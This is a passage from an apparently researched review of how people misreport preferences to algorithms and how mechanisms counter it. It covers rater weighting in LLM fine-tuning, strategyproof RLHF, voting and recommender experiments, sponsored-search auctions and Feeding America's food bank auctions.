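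1. The company sends out questions with two possible answers, such as whether Route A was congested between 5:20 and 5:40. Each rater privately holds a probability that the first answer is right, and reports a probability that may be different.
2. The company averages the reports, giving each rater influence in proportion to their current weight, and trains the model on the result.
3. The company later learns which answers were right and updates the weights.

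The check in the third step comes from road sensors. California's transport department collects data from nearly 40,000 of them but releases it to outside companies after a delay. The data arrives too late to replace the drivers' reports but can still be used to score them.

Everyone starts with a weight of 1. If $\ell_i^t$ is rater $i$'s average squared error in round $t$, the new weight is

$$w_i^{t+1} = w_i^t\,(1 - \alpha\,\ell_i^t),$$

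where $\alpha$ sets how severely the company punishes errors. Weights only ever fall, but those of accurate raters fall more slowly, so their share of the total grows.

Hao and Duan assume that each rater wants to maximize long-term influence, which they measure as the expected sum of the rater's weights over all rounds. A mechanism is truthful if honest reports make this sum at least as large as any misreports would. Their rule passes because of a property of squared errors. If Ana believes that congestion has probability $q$ and reports $r$, her expected error is

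$$(r-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

Only the first term depends on her report, and it is zero when she is honest. Each weight is a multiple of the one before, so an avoidable error also lowers all her later weights.

Many plausible rules lack this property. Suppose the company gives a rater a weight of 1 if her error is at most 0.2, a weight of 0.5 if it is larger but at most 0.5, and a weight of 0 otherwise. A rater who is 60% sure expects a weight of 0.3 if she reports 60% and 0.6 if she reports 80%. Hedge, the algorithm that Huh and Kandasamy use with a lottery, also rewards some exaggeration when it multiplies weights by $e^{-\eta\ell}$, but the incentive is small. With 50 raters, 500 rounds and the value of $\eta$ that Hao and Duan use, a rater who is 80% sure does best to report about 81%.

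Regret here is the squared error of the weighted average minus that of the single most accurate rater, added up over all rounds. With $\alpha = \tfrac{2}{3}\sqrt{2\ln N/T}$, it is at most

$$3\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{2}}.$$

For five raters and 500 rounds, the bound is about 60, or 0.12 per round. Always answering "50%" gives a loss of 0.25 per round, so the guarantee has some value, but 500 weekly rounds take almost ten years. Lowering the bound to 0.05 per round would take about 2,900 rounds.

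The rule is robust to some faulty checks. If a check is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the reports, the best report differs from the honest one by at most $\varepsilon$, and the average regret rises by at most $2\varepsilon$. With 5% faulty checks, a rater who is 90% sure does best to report 86%. Newcomers can overtake established raters, but slowly. With five raters and 500 rounds, a newcomer who starts with a tenth of a veteran's weight and has an average squared error 0.1 below the veteran's may need about 430 rounds to catch up.

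### Raters who care about the answer

The proof of truthfulness covers raters who want weight for its own sake or for payments that depend on it, but not raters who want a particular answer. Suppose Ana owns a shop on Route B and wants the company to send drivers past it. She is 60% sure that Route A is congested but reports 100%. If all five raters have equal weights, her lie raises the company's estimate by 8 percentage points. In a game of 500 rounds, lying on every question in a round lowers her expected weight by less than 1%, and lying on only one of twenty questions lowers it by about 0.04%.

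The lie becomes more effective as her record improves, and it moves the estimate by 36 points once she has 90% of the influence. This is again the problem of someone saving credibility for a large lie, and an accuracy score that changes slowly does little to prevent it.

### Results with simulated raters

Hao and Duan first simulated five raters who answered 20 questions a round. The best rater's reports were within 0.1 of the right answer. The second's were about 0.5 away, equivalent to saying "fifty-fifty", and the other three leaned toward the wrong answer. After 500 rounds, the best rater had over 90% of the influence. In a version where the company can ask only one rater per round, the best rater's chance of being asked rose to nearly 80% after 2,500 rounds. Finding the best rater in this group is an easy test, because the other raters' reports contain no useful information unless the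 company reverses them.

With 50 raters, average regret per round fell toward zero under the new rule, but not under Hedge, the median of all reports, or expectation-maximization (EM), a method that estimates the right answers and the raters' reliability together without checking either. The result for Hedge is puzzling because a rater acting in her own best interest would exaggerate by less than one percentage point, too little to cause lasting regret. The simulated raters probably lied by more than was in their interest, but the description of the experiment doesn't include how they chose their lies.

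The second set of tests used GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The task was to decide whether a radio channel was busy or idle, based on a dataset of about 500,000 Wi-Fi transmissions. The raters were radio users whose beliefs came from signal measurements of varying quality. Over 20 rounds, each with 20,000 training examples and 5,000 test questions, Hao and Duan's rule had a higher win rate than the median, which came second, and than EM, Hedge and two other methods.

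The win rate is the share of test questions that the trained model gets right and the original model gets wrong. It doesn't subtract questions that only the original model gets right, so a model with a high win rate can still make new mistakes. The regret bound doesn't explain the result either, because for five raters and 20 rounds it allows a regret of 0.6 per round, more than twice the loss from always answering "50%".

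### From customers' tastes to road sensors

*Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) had already presented this rule, with the same formula, step size and regret bound. The two papers differ mainly in what the company checks reports against. In the earlier paper, the company releases the updated model and observes which of two answers customers prefer, so it tests one group's tastes against another's. The later paper restricts the questions to those with a correct answer in the physical world.

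The 2024 simulations used summaries of Reddit posts, with randomly generated preferences for raters and customers. They compared the rule with plain averaging and the median. The 2026 paper replaces averaging with the adaptive methods above and adds the results on newcomers, faulty checks and asking one rater at a time.

In 2024, Hao and Duan argued that the median makes people lie, because each person wants the company to use their report and so shifts it toward the others'. The later proof shows only that the median can have linear regret, for example when one rater is always right and most are wrong. The median is truthful when people want the outcome to be close to their own ideal, as with the thermostat. Whether a rule is truthful therefore depends on whether raters want influence or a particular result.

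### Taking the median of people's preferences

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) assume that raters want a particular result. They treat each rater's preferences as valid and look for the model behavior with the highest average value to all $k$ raters. There is no outcome to check the feedback against, and it all arrives in one batch, so no rater builds up a record.

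Each answer has known features, and its value to a rater is a weighted sum of them. One of the paper's examples has two features, which could be clarity and detail. Ana cares only about clarity and Ben only about detail. Answer A scores 1/2 on both, while answer B scores 3/4 on clarity and 0 on detail. The developer picks the answer with the higher total reported value.

| Ana's reported weights | Reported total for A | Reported total for B | Choice | True value to Ana |
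|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity 1, detail 0 (honest) | 1 | 0.75 | A | 0.5 |
| Clarity 1, detail −1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | B | 0.75 |

Ana gains by pretending to dislike detail, and Ben gets nothing.

Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that a single strategic rater can do much more damage than this, making a recent method for maximizing total welfare perform almost as badly as possible. In their construction, the rater disagrees strongly with everyone else and overstates her interest in a feature that nobody cares about. For instance, if the answers she likes happen to use British spelling, she can claim to love British spelling. Nobody else's ratings offset the claim, so the method chooses her answers.

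Ruling out manipulation completely can also reduce welfare. With $k$ raters, any strategyproof method achieves, in the worst case, at most $1/k$ of the best possible average welfare, or a tenth with ten raters, and more data doesn't raise this limit. The proof turns ratings into votes and applies the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which leaves only two kinds of method: following one fixed rater, which fails if all the others want the opposite, and choosing between two fixed options, which fails if both are nearly worthless to everyone.

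Their own rule, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs (maximum likelihood estimates), leaves a small incentive to lie:

1. It estimates each rater's feature weights from $n$ comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, it takes the median of the raters' weights. Because of the margins of error, this gives a range of possible medians.
3. It chooses the behavior that has the highest value in the worst case within that range.

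If three raters give detail weights of −0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the third can claim 5 and the median is still 0.3. This protection requires that the model can vary each feature independently of the others, which isn't the case when it has to choose between answers A and B. If there are $d$ features, and leaving out logarithmic factors, the guarantees are

$$\text{gain from lying} = O\!\left(\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}\right), \qquad \text{welfare loss} = O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}} + \kappa^* k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}\right).$$

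Here $\kappa$ is small if a rater's comparisons cover everything the model might do, and $\kappa^*$ is small if all raters' comparisons cover the best behavior. The first condition is harder to meet, but it matters because a lie could push the model toward behavior far from the best. If the number of raters doubles, each must make four times as many comparisons to keep the second part of the welfare loss constant.

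The first part shrinks with more raters only if the median weight approaches the average weight. This assumption is reasonable when raters' feelings are spread symmetrically, but not when a minority feels strongly. Suppose six of ten raters have a weight of −0.1 on detail and four have a weight of 1. The average is 0.34, so more detail would be better for the group, but the median is −0.1, so the rule minimizes detail. The four can't gain by exaggerating because the median ignores how strongly they feel, even when they are sincere. Kleine Buening and colleagues report no experiments, so it is unclear how often this would matter with real ratings.

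### Paying for honesty when nobody learns the answer

Some questions have a right answer that the developer never finds out. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) considers people who label images for pay. Looking at an image takes effort, so people may guess as well as lie. The payments can depend only on what everyone reports.

A simple scheme pays a bonus when two people agree. Suppose an image is equally likely to show a cat or a dog, and Ana and Ben each identify it correctly 80% of the time. They agree 68% of the time if both look and report honestly, but only 50% of the time if Ana guesses. The bonus has to be at least $c/0.18$, or about 5.6 times the cost $c$ of looking. But if the developer knows only that both are right at least 60% of the time, they might agree as little as 52% of the time, so the bonus has to be at least $50c$ to be safe.

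To set the lower bonus, the developer has to learn how accurate people are from their reports alone. If the bonus is too low at first, people guess, and the developer misjudges their accuracy and sets the next bonus wrong too. The Distributionally Robust Adaptive Mechanism (DRAM) of Han and colleagues avoids this by starting with payments that keep people honest under every distribution of observations that is still plausible. As honest reports come in, fewer distributions remain plausible and the payments can fall. With high probability, each person does best by being honest throughout, provided the others are honest. The regret is of order $N\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithmic factors, and no adaptive mechanism can do better in the worst case.

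Han and colleagues assume that people care only about the current round. Someone who plans ahead might label carelessly at first to keep payments high, much as a patient buyer refuses fair prices to get lower ones later. It is also impossible to tell from the reports whether everyone has swapped "cat" and "dog", because consistently swapped labels contain the same information.

### A minority preference is not an error

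The four papers make different assumptions about whether a report can be wrong.

| Paper | What it compares reports with | Can a sincere report be wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| Hao and Duan, 2026 | Facts that the company later verifies | Yes |
| Hao and Duan, 2024 | What customers turn out to prefer | Only as a forecast of customers' choices |
| Kleine Buening and colleagues | Nothing | No |
| Han and colleagues | Other people's reports | Yes, but nobody can check |

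The 2024 model treats a rater's own preference as their belief about what customers will prefer, but the two differ for anyone with unusual tastes. Suppose 70% of customers like brief answers and Ana always likes detailed ones. If she reports her own taste, her average squared error is 0.7, compared with 0.3 for someone who always favors brief answers. With five raters and 100 rounds, as in one of the 2024 simulations, she ends up with about 0.6% of that person's weight. She would do best to report a 70% preference for brief answers, which matches customers' preferences but hides her own.

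EM penalizes disagreement with the majority even without customers. Suppose EM initially assumes that each of five raters is right 70% of the time, and the four raters other than Ana prefer the brief answer. If Ana agrees with them, EM estimates the chance that she is right at about 99%. If she prefers the detailed answer, the estimate is about 7%. Hao and Duan use this kind of calculation to show that raters gain by siding with the majority. On questions of taste, the same calculation treats a sincere minority as unreliable.

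Payments for agreement have a similar effect when people report tastes, because they pay anyone with unusual tastes to imitate the others.

An assistant could limit track-record weighting to factual questions, such as whether a guest will arrive before six, and leave people's influence over matters of taste unchanged. It could also score Ana's predictions about herself, such as whether she will need the car on Saturday, which avoids comparing her with the majority. But squared errors still penalize people whose lives are hard to predict. If Ana's illness gives her a 50% chance of needing the car, her expected error is 0.25 even when she is honest, while a flatmate who can be 95% sure has an expected error of about 0.05. After 100 predictions, with $\alpha$ set for five people and 500 rounds, she has about a third of his weight.

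### What programmed raters can test

Simulations can show how quickly weights change, how much adding raters slows learning, and how a rule performs when the theoretical bound is too loose to be useful. They could also test behavior the theorem doesn't cover, such as raters being honest for 400 rounds and then lying about the questions that affect them.

The person who writes the simulation decides how raters behave. Hao and Duan's regret proof assumes honest reports, based on their earlier result that honesty is best, and a simulation that makes the same assumption can't test whether people would be honest. Their radio data can't test this either, because the measurements don't come from anyone with a stake in the result.

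Real raters would have to understand that honesty maximizes their weight, or trust someone who told them so. They might be overconfident, care more about the answer than about their weight, or coordinate their reports with friends. A simulated rater whose weight has fallen to 1% keeps answering every question, but a person might stop trying or open a new account. A new account helps less if the system limits the influence of newcomers.

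## Laboratory experiments with people

Researchers have studied when people misreport, and what stops them, by paying volunteers to rate songs, vote on invented projects and play the role of workers whose employers can respond to good results by demanding more. In the voting experiments, the researchers set how much each outcome is worth to each participant, so they can compare participants' claims with the true values.

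### Training a music recommender

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people behave differently when they believe an algorithm is learning from them. They recruited 750 people online and analyzed the behavior of 657, excluding those who had technical problems, failed attention checks or had extreme results. Each person used a custom music player for two five-minute sessions, in which they could like, dislike, skip or restart songs.

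The researchers told half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about the musical tastes of the general population. Before the second session, they also told some people that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave a third group no such information. The player actually chose every song at random, so differences in behavior could not come from differences in the recommendations.

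People who heard that likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, about 80% more than the 6.4 rated by people who heard that listening time mattered. People who were promised recommendations rated 3.6 more songs, skipped 3.0 more within the first five seconds and listened to each song for roughly 18% less time. They seem to have given up some listening so that the algorithm would have more to learn from. The promise had a larger effect on people who often used music services, leading them to rate 4.7 more songs, compared with 1.5 more for the rest.

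One result fits this explanation less well. People who only want better recommendations should care how the algorithm learns only if it will recommend something to them. But Cen and colleagues found no clear sign that the information mattered more to participants who expected recommendations, so some may just have been following instructions. The researchers reply that the listening-time group rated fewer songs than the group with no information, although its instructions never mentioned ratings. They add that the promise of recommendations didn't tell people how to behave.

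The experiment measured how much feedback people gave but not which songs they really liked, so all the extra ratings may have been sincere.

### Helping an algorithm and hiding from it

Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or "hide" things from them in daily life. About 47% described doing so, 28% said they did not, and 25% gave unclear answers. These shares are rough because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten sessions, and the share of "yes" answers had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across them. The question also gave examples of such behavior, which may have prompted some people to report it.

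Some participants were trying to help the algorithm. One who wanted to hear more punk gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated by the punk band Blink-182. The rating misreported their opinion of the song but gave the algorithm useful information about the genre they wanted. Others left a playlist running for a day or two to get more music like it.

Other people wanted the algorithm to know less about them. They used private browsing, kept several accounts, or didn't press "like" on songs they enjoyed because they feared getting too many similar ones. One person pressed "like" on videos they didn't enjoy and "dislike" on ones they did, to stay unpredictable. Cen and colleagues looked for themes in the answers by hand but did not count how many people helped the algorithm and how many hid their preferences from it.

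Even the people who hid things mostly wanted better recommendations for themselves, and this harmed nobody else. Their situation is similar to that of one person using one assistant, and their false signals often correct for a system that gives too much weight to a single click. If Ana uses a false rating to say "more of this genre, but not this band", the assistant should give her a way to say that directly instead of penalizing her for the mismatch.

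People also try to influence what an algorithm shows others, which is closer to the situation of a shared assistant. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) surveyed 100 users, 32 of whom had deliberately engaged with content, or avoided doing so, to change other people's feeds. One had ignored a post, hoping the platform would show it to fewer people, and another wanted to help users in need reach a larger audience. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) describes earlier research on TikTok users who changed whom they followed and what they shared, partly to resist the suppression of marginalized identities. The findings are small-scale or self-reported, but they suggest that people who distort their signals at others' expense may believe they are doing good.

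A temporary change in people's behavior can also have a lasting effect on a system that learns from it, even if nobody intended the change as a signal. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. The recommender learned from people's behavior during the campaign, and the platform remained more engaging after the campaign ended.

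### Exaggeration when someone else loses

In *Mechanisms for Efficient Voting with Private Information about Preferences*, Engelmann and Grimm (2008; journal version 2012) tested a situation much closer to Ana and Ben's argument about the heating. Two people always want different versions of a project. Getting their way is worth 30 pence to someone who cares mildly and 60 pence to someone who cares strongly, while the loser gets nothing. Both strengths are equally likely, and people see only their own. Each says "strong" or "weak", the stronger claim wins, and a coin toss settles ties.

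Two honest people earn an average of 26.25 pence each per decision, and two people who always say "strong" earn 22.5 each. When someone who always says "strong" is paired with an honest partner, that person earns 33.75 and the partner earns 15. So in a single decision, nobody can expect to earn more than by saying "strong".

The participants played 40 rounds under different conditions. In the table, efficiency is 50% if a coin flip makes every decision and 100% if the person who cares more always wins.

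| Condition | Weak preferences reported truthfully | Strong preferences reported truthfully | Efficiency | Efficiency in theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New partner each round | 7% | 97% | 52% | 50% |
| New partner each round, at most 20 strong claims | 86% | 85% | 87% | about 100% |
| Same partner throughout | 12% | 98% | 55% | 75% |
| Group of four, partners drawn at random | 13% | 98% | 56% | 72% |
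| Group of four, partners chosen | 31% | 94% | 62% | 75% |
| Same partner, true preferences revealed after each round | 6% | 99% | 52% | 100% |
| Same partner, four decisions per round | 19% | 92% | 57% | 81% |

When people had a new partner in each round, they lied almost as much as the theory predicts. They exaggerated 93% of their weak preferences, and half of the 24 participants reported a strong preference every time. Engelmann and Grimm note that people cooperated less than other researchers have found in prisoner's dilemma games with changing partners, where people also gain by acting against the common interest.

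The quota is Jackson and Sonnenschein's mechanism, applied to decisions that arrive one at a time. It had a very large effect, although each condition had only three separate groups of eight people. Some of the remaining lies were unavoidable, because the number of strong preferences a person has over 40 rounds differs from 20 by about 2.5 on average. Even someone as honest as the quota allows therefore misreports about 6% of the time, while the participants misreported about 15% of the time. Some said in a questionnaire that they had felt strongly about many early rounds and had begun to save their claims for later.

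### Repetition without a rule

Keeping the same partner for all 40 rounds made almost no difference. The theoretical figure of 75% assumes that people treat the relationship as open-ended and settle on a routine. In this routine, each person makes one strong and one weak claim every two rounds, and if either departs from it, both say "strong" for the next 16 rounds. But always saying "strong" is also an equilibrium, and three of the eight pairs did exactly as badly as if they had always said it. One pair achieved 71% of the gain that the routine offers.

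One possible reason is that people couldn't tell whether a partner was lying. Engelmann and Grimm tested this by showing each partner's true preference after every round, in effect a free and perfect audit. Truthful reports of weak preferences were, if anything, rarer. After catching their partner in a single lie, some players seem to have said "strong" in every later round. According to the questionnaires, some people in most conditions also overestimated their own honesty and underestimated other people's, so they punished partners who were no less honest than they were.

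So exposing people who exaggerate to a shared assistant may achieve nothing if others have to decide for themselves how to respond. Ben could punish Ana only by exaggerating too, which made honesty even less attractive to her. An assistant could announce a measured penalty instead, but this experiment didn't test one.

It is also hard for a pair to agree, without talking, on how many strong claims are too many. Deciding on four projects at once should make this easier, since two strong claims out of four is an obvious limit. The share of weak preferences reported truthfully did rise to 19%, but people also understated more of their strong preferences, so efficiency barely changed. With a quota, pairs don't have to agree on a limit because everyone knows it from the start.

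Letting people choose their partners helped more. In three of the seven groups of four, two relatively honest people kept choosing each other and reported between 42% and 77% of their weak preferences truthfully. Across all seven groups, the two people in each group who most often reported weak preferences truthfully earned 8.6% more on average than the other two. Choosing partners gives people a way to punish exaggeration without exaggerating themselves. Colleagues may be able to choose partners in this way, but flatmates who share heating can't easily do so.

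Repetition can work better in other games. Engelmann and Grimm cite a study by Todd Kaplan and Bradley Ruffle in which pairs repeatedly decided who would enter a market. The players coordinated well on an efficient way of using their private information. Engelmann and Grimm suggest that these players tried harder because they had more to gain.

### Budgets of votes that are hard to use perfectly

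A quota of 20 strong claims is easy to understand, but a budget of votes that people can spread as they like requires more calculation, because the best use of a vote depends on how everyone else will use theirs. *An experimental study of storable votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006) tested whether people could manage such a budget.

The main sessions involved 182 students at two Californian universities. In groups of two, three or six, they voted on two or three proposals in a row. Each person had one ordinary vote for each proposal, plus as many bonus votes as there were proposals, to use whenever they liked. When a proposal came up, the computer showed each person their own value for it, between −100 and 100. They earned the size of that value, ignoring its sign, if the vote went their way and nothing otherwise. Most sessions repeated this 30 times, with new groups each time.

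With two voters and two proposals, an extra vote on the first proposal raises a person's chance of winning that decision by as much as it lowers their chance of winning the second. The second is worth 50 on average, so the best strategy is to cast all three available votes if the first is worth more than 50 and only one if it is worth less.

Most people followed a different rule. They typically cast one vote when they cared little, two when they cared moderately and three when they cared a lot, with cutoffs that varied from person to person. But nearly everyone cast more votes when they cared more. In every two-proposal session, more than half of the participants departed from this pattern in at most two of their 30 decisions. Participants also became more consistent with practice.

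These imperfect strategies achieved nearly the same results as equilibrium strategies would have. With two voters, any strategy that always assigns more votes to stronger preferences improves on ordinary voting for the pair as a whole, so people can benefit from a vote budget without working out the equilibrium. The most common pattern also resembles the one that two people would choose if they cooperated. On Casella and colleagues' scale, where 0% means that chance settles every disagreement and 100% means that the side with more at stake always wins, cooperation would achieve 44% and self-interested play 37%.

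The benefit depends heavily on group size, however. Compared with ordinary votes, storable votes produced an average gain of 38% with two voters and 4% with six, but a loss of 3% with three. When two people disagree, ordinary votes always tie, so almost any information about strength of feeling helps. With three people, a majority vote already works well, and a budget can do harm by leaving people with unequal numbers of votes. If Ana has saved her votes while Ben and Carla have spent theirs, she can outvote both of them on the last question even if she hardly cares about it. The theory predicts that storable votes do better in longer sequences and larger groups, but an assistant for three flatmates with only a few decisions to link should probably use a simple majority.

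Engelmann and Grimm describe a similar pattern in experiments by Rafael Hortala-Vallve and Aniol Llorente-Saguer, in which people knew all their preferences in advance and divided their votes among the issues. With two issues, participants generally voted as the theory predicted. With more than two, they departed from the prediction more often, but the outcomes remained almost as efficient.

In the experiments by Casella and colleagues and by Engelmann and Grimm, participants could misreport how strongly they felt but not which side they preferred. Neither experiment shows whether people would discover the tactic of claiming to prefer the side they oppose if an assistant compensated them for losing.

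### Hiding ability

People may also conceal how much they can do. An employer who sees that a worker is productive may raise the worker's targets or cut the rate of pay, so the worker has a reason to hold back. Economists call this the ratchet effect. The same logic leads a patient buyer to refuse a fair price in order to get a lower one later.

For example, suppose Ana can pack 100 boxes a day at £1 a box, and each box costs her effort worth 20 pence. If she works at full speed, she gains £80 on the first day. Her employer then cuts the rate to 60 pence, and she gains only £40 a day from then on. If she packs 60 boxes a day, the rate stays at £1 and she gains £48 every day. Holding back costs her £32 on the first day and earns her an extra £8 on each later day, so it pays if her discount factor is above 0.8.

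In *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*, Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2011) studied the ratchet effect with a model and an experiment. They observed substantial ratchet effects when the labor market had no competition. Competition nearly eliminated these effects, as their model predicted.

Competition can remove Ana's reason to hold back. If a rival firm that has seen her record offers her 80 pence a box, she can gain £60 a day by working at full speed, more than she gains by holding back. Her employer can no longer use what it has learned to push her pay down to 60 pence. A household assistant usually has no rival, so Ana can't switch to one that treats her better after she admits that she cooks quickly.

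### How far ahead people looked

Engelmann and Grimm paid participants at the end of the session, so a strong claim in round 40 was worth as much as one in round 1, and impatience gave people no reason to use their quota early. Some people still ran out, but people also understated about 11% of their strong preferences when they had claims left. An assistant could reduce this by showing people how many claims they have left and how many an average person would have used by then.

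People looked less far ahead when the benefits of honesty depended on how someone else would respond. In the groups that chose their own partners, participants reported 44% of their weak preferences truthfully in the first ten rounds and about 27% in the remaining thirty. They may have tried to build a reputation for honesty at first and stopped when others did not respond.

The difference between these results suggests that people plan reasonably well when a rule shows how a claim will hurt them later, and poorly when they have to guess. The ratchet experiment fits this explanation only if workers could easily foresee what their employers would do. None of these experiments tested whether someone would stay honest for months to make one large lie believable.

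### Small stakes and assigned preferences

The incentives in the voting experiment were small. Over 40 decisions, two honest partners would have earned £10.50 each, and two who always exaggerated would have earned £9.00 each. To gain the extra £1.50 each, a pair had to reach a complicated understanding without talking. Engelmann and Grimm acknowledge that people might have tried harder if exaggeration had led to worse results. They add that talking or a separate way to punish others might help. Flatmates have both, although they could also use conversation to collude.

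The experiment was also an unusually easy test of the quota. Because the researchers assigned the preferences, they knew that everyone would care strongly half of the time on average, and they set the limit at exactly half. No participant had a reason, such as an illness, to care strongly in every round, and nobody could influence the limit by exaggerating beforehand. The results show that people can use a well-chosen quota, but not how they would react to one that doesn't suit them.

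The participants also did not deal with an AI system that could question them or explain its decisions. In the voting experiments, the computer only applied a fixed rule. In the music experiment, people believed an algorithm was learning from them, but the player chose songs at random. People may find it easier to exaggerate to a machine than to a person, or harder if they think the machine can check what they say.

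Longer experiments with people would be expensive, so researchers may want to use language models instead. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared people with AI "digital twins" meant to answer as they would, including on questions about strategic behavior toward recommenders. When asked how fair it is to target people by demographic group, the twins gave average ratings similar to those of the people they represented, but their answers clustered more closely around the middle. Twins with the same tendency would be poor substitutes in a test of exaggeration, because the people who always say 10 matter most in such a test.

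## Deployed systems: inflated claims in advertising, food banks and shared computing

Advertisers report their preferences to the same automated system again and again, as do food banks and engineers who share a cluster of computers, with real money, food or computing time at stake. Researchers have studied these reports and how better rules could change them, but they can't count the lies as Engelmann and Grimm could, because Engelmann and Grimm had assigned their participants' preferences themselves.

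### Advertisers who bid too little

Search engines auction ad positions next to their search results. In 2002, Overture, which Yahoo bought the following year, gave the top position to the highest bidder and charged each advertiser its own bid per click. Advertisers could change their bids at any time. In *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions*, Edelman and Ostrovsky (2007) studied all bids for 1,000 of Overture's top keywords between June 2002 and June 2003.

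Under this rule, advertisers gain by understating what a click is worth to them. Suppose a click is worth 60 cents to one advertiser and 80 cents to another. If the first bids 60 cents, the second takes the top place with 61. The first can't profitably go higher, so it drops to the minimum of 5 cents and keeps second place for much less. The second then drops to 6 cents, and the two outbid each other a penny at a time until the bids are back at 60 cents.

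Edelman and Ostrovsky found this sawtooth pattern for most keywords and most of the year. Automatic bidding software made it worse. Advertisers told Overture's program the most they would pay for a click, and it raised and lowered their bids. Advertisers probably had little reason to lie to the program, because Kolumbus and Nisan's theory predicts that people tell their own agents the truth in auctions where winners pay what they bid.

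The understatement is easy to recognize even without knowing an advertiser's true value, because a click is unlikely to be worth 60 cents at one moment and 6 cents a few minutes later. If an advertiser steadily bid 40 cents for a click worth 80 cents, its bids would not show this kind of swing.

Because of the cycling, the advertiser who valued the top place most held it only about half the time. To estimate the effect on revenue, Edelman and Ostrovsky compared Overture's auction with a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, which charges each advertiser for the clicks it takes from the others and makes honest bidding the best strategy in a single auction. They used each advertiser's highest bid in a week as its value, which probably understates the true value. They estimated that the VCG auction would have raised revenue by 7% to 9% for keywords with an average of at least ten bidders, but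 lowered it by 24% to 34% across all keywords. Their figures imply that at most about one keyword in nine averaged ten or more bidders, although they consider these keywords the most relevant because competition was growing.

The two advertisers above show why honesty can cost the seller money. An ad in second place gets 77.7% as many clicks as one in first place. The higher bidder takes first place and so deprives the other advertiser of 22.3% of the first-place clicks. Each click is worth 60 cents to that advertiser, so the VCG auction charges the higher bidder about 13 cents per click. The other advertiser displaces nobody and pays nothing. During the price cycle, the top bidder pays about 33 cents on average.

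Google and Yahoo later used rules based on second-price auctions, in which the price depends on the next-highest bid. To see whether rankings had settled, Edelman and Ostrovsky recorded the top ad for ten keywords about every seven minutes for 12 days in 2005. On both search engines, the top ad typically changed after 14 minutes. Two websites competing for "mesothelioma" kept replacing each other at the top on Yahoo, often by the next observation. But one travel company held the top place for "car rent" on Yahoo throughout. Edelman and Ostrovsky had no bid data for this period and couldn't rule out technical causes, so this is weaker evidence than the Overture data.

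They considered letting advertisers change their bids only a few times a day, but warned that this would delay honest changes and might make collusion easier. The advertisers in these data were reacting to one another, so the data don't show how they would respond to a seller that learned a minimum price from their own past bids, as in the pricing models.

Flatmates who bid tokens and pay what they bid would face the same incentive. If Ana knew that Ben rarely bid more than 5 for the car, she would bid 6 no matter how much she needed it.

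### A currency for food banks

Feeding America, a US nonprofit, distributes donated food by the truckload to more than 200 regional food banks. The economist Canice Prendergast helped redesign its method in 2005 and later assessed the results. *How Food Banks Use Markets to Feed the Poor* (Prendergast, 2017) explains that food banks previously waited in a queue, where a bank's position depended on how much food it had received relative to a measure of poverty in its area. A bank at the front had four to six hours to accept or refuse a load, and refusing counted against its position as much as accepting did.

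A "yes" therefore revealed little about what a bank needed. The Idaho Food Bank, for example, was offered potatoes when it already had a warehouse full of them. Altmann estimates in *Choice by Design* that banks were about three times as willing to accept a given load under the queue as they are now, because they didn't know when the next offer would come. Feeding America couldn't correct for this, since it supplied only about a quarter of the banks' food and knew little about the rest.

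Since July 2005, food banks have bid for loads with an artificial currency called shares. Each bank received a starting budget in proportion to the poverty measure. Auctions take place twice each weekday, and the highest sealed bid wins. Every night, Feeding America redistributes the spent shares according to the same measure. Banks can save shares but can't exchange them for money. Marketplace's *How a market system helps Feeding America distribute food* (2025) reports that the auctions still run twice a day.

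Nobody has to decide whether a bid is honest, because a food bank that bids too much for pasta has fewer shares left for things it needs more. It also can't get a bigger allowance by bidding high, since the allowance depends on poverty in its area rather than on its past bids. An assistant that set next year's quota from this year's requests would let users raise their quota by exaggerating what they need.

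Food banks still have some reason to bid less than a load is worth to them, since winners pay their own bids. Prendergast argued for charging the second-highest bid instead, but other members of the design group thought "you pay what you bid" would be clearer. Because bids are sealed and each auction has a deadline, food banks can't repeatedly outbid one another by small amounts, as Overture's advertisers did.

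### What the bids revealed

Under the queue, every pound of food had counted the same. In 64,570 auctions between 2005 and 2011, a pound of cereal cost as much as 49 pounds of fresh produce. Food banks already had plenty of produce from other donors, so they put little value on more. For about 5% of loads the price was negative, so a bank received shares for taking the food.

Prendergast divided the banks into those that bought more of the expensive foods than average and those that bought less. Compared with the old system, the second group received 66% more of the cheap foods and 10% more of the expensive ones. The first group received less of both, partly because it left more of its shares unspent, which lowered prices for everyone else.

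Banks' needs also changed quickly. If the two groups are defined by their purchases over five years, ignoring differences in saving, the second group took 20% more cheap food than under the queue. If they are defined by purchases over two months, it took 94% more. A survey of each bank's usual needs would therefore have missed much of the benefit. Similarly, an assistant that learned Ana's average preferences would still need to find out that she has an exam this week.

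Prendergast (2022), in *The Allocation of Food to Food Banks*, estimates that the change raised the value of the food by 21%, or $115 million a year, and saved another $16 million a year in transport. Food donations also rose by over 100 million pounds.

Altmann made a separate estimate from bids placed between 2014 and 2017, including losing ones. He couldn't see the banks' inventories, so he inferred them from how banks bid after winning. A bank that had just won a load usually stopped bidding for similar food, even when the price was close to zero, and started again some days later. He estimates that the gain over the queue was equivalent to 32.7% more food, with 88% of banks better off on average. He attributes 36% of the gain to letting banks signal how much they want each load, and 48% to offering the day's loads together instead of one at a time. An assistant might likewise do better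 by asking about several upcoming decisions at once.

These estimates assume that food banks bid optimally. They allow for bids that differ from true values for ordinary strategic reasons, but they don't measure how many reports were false.

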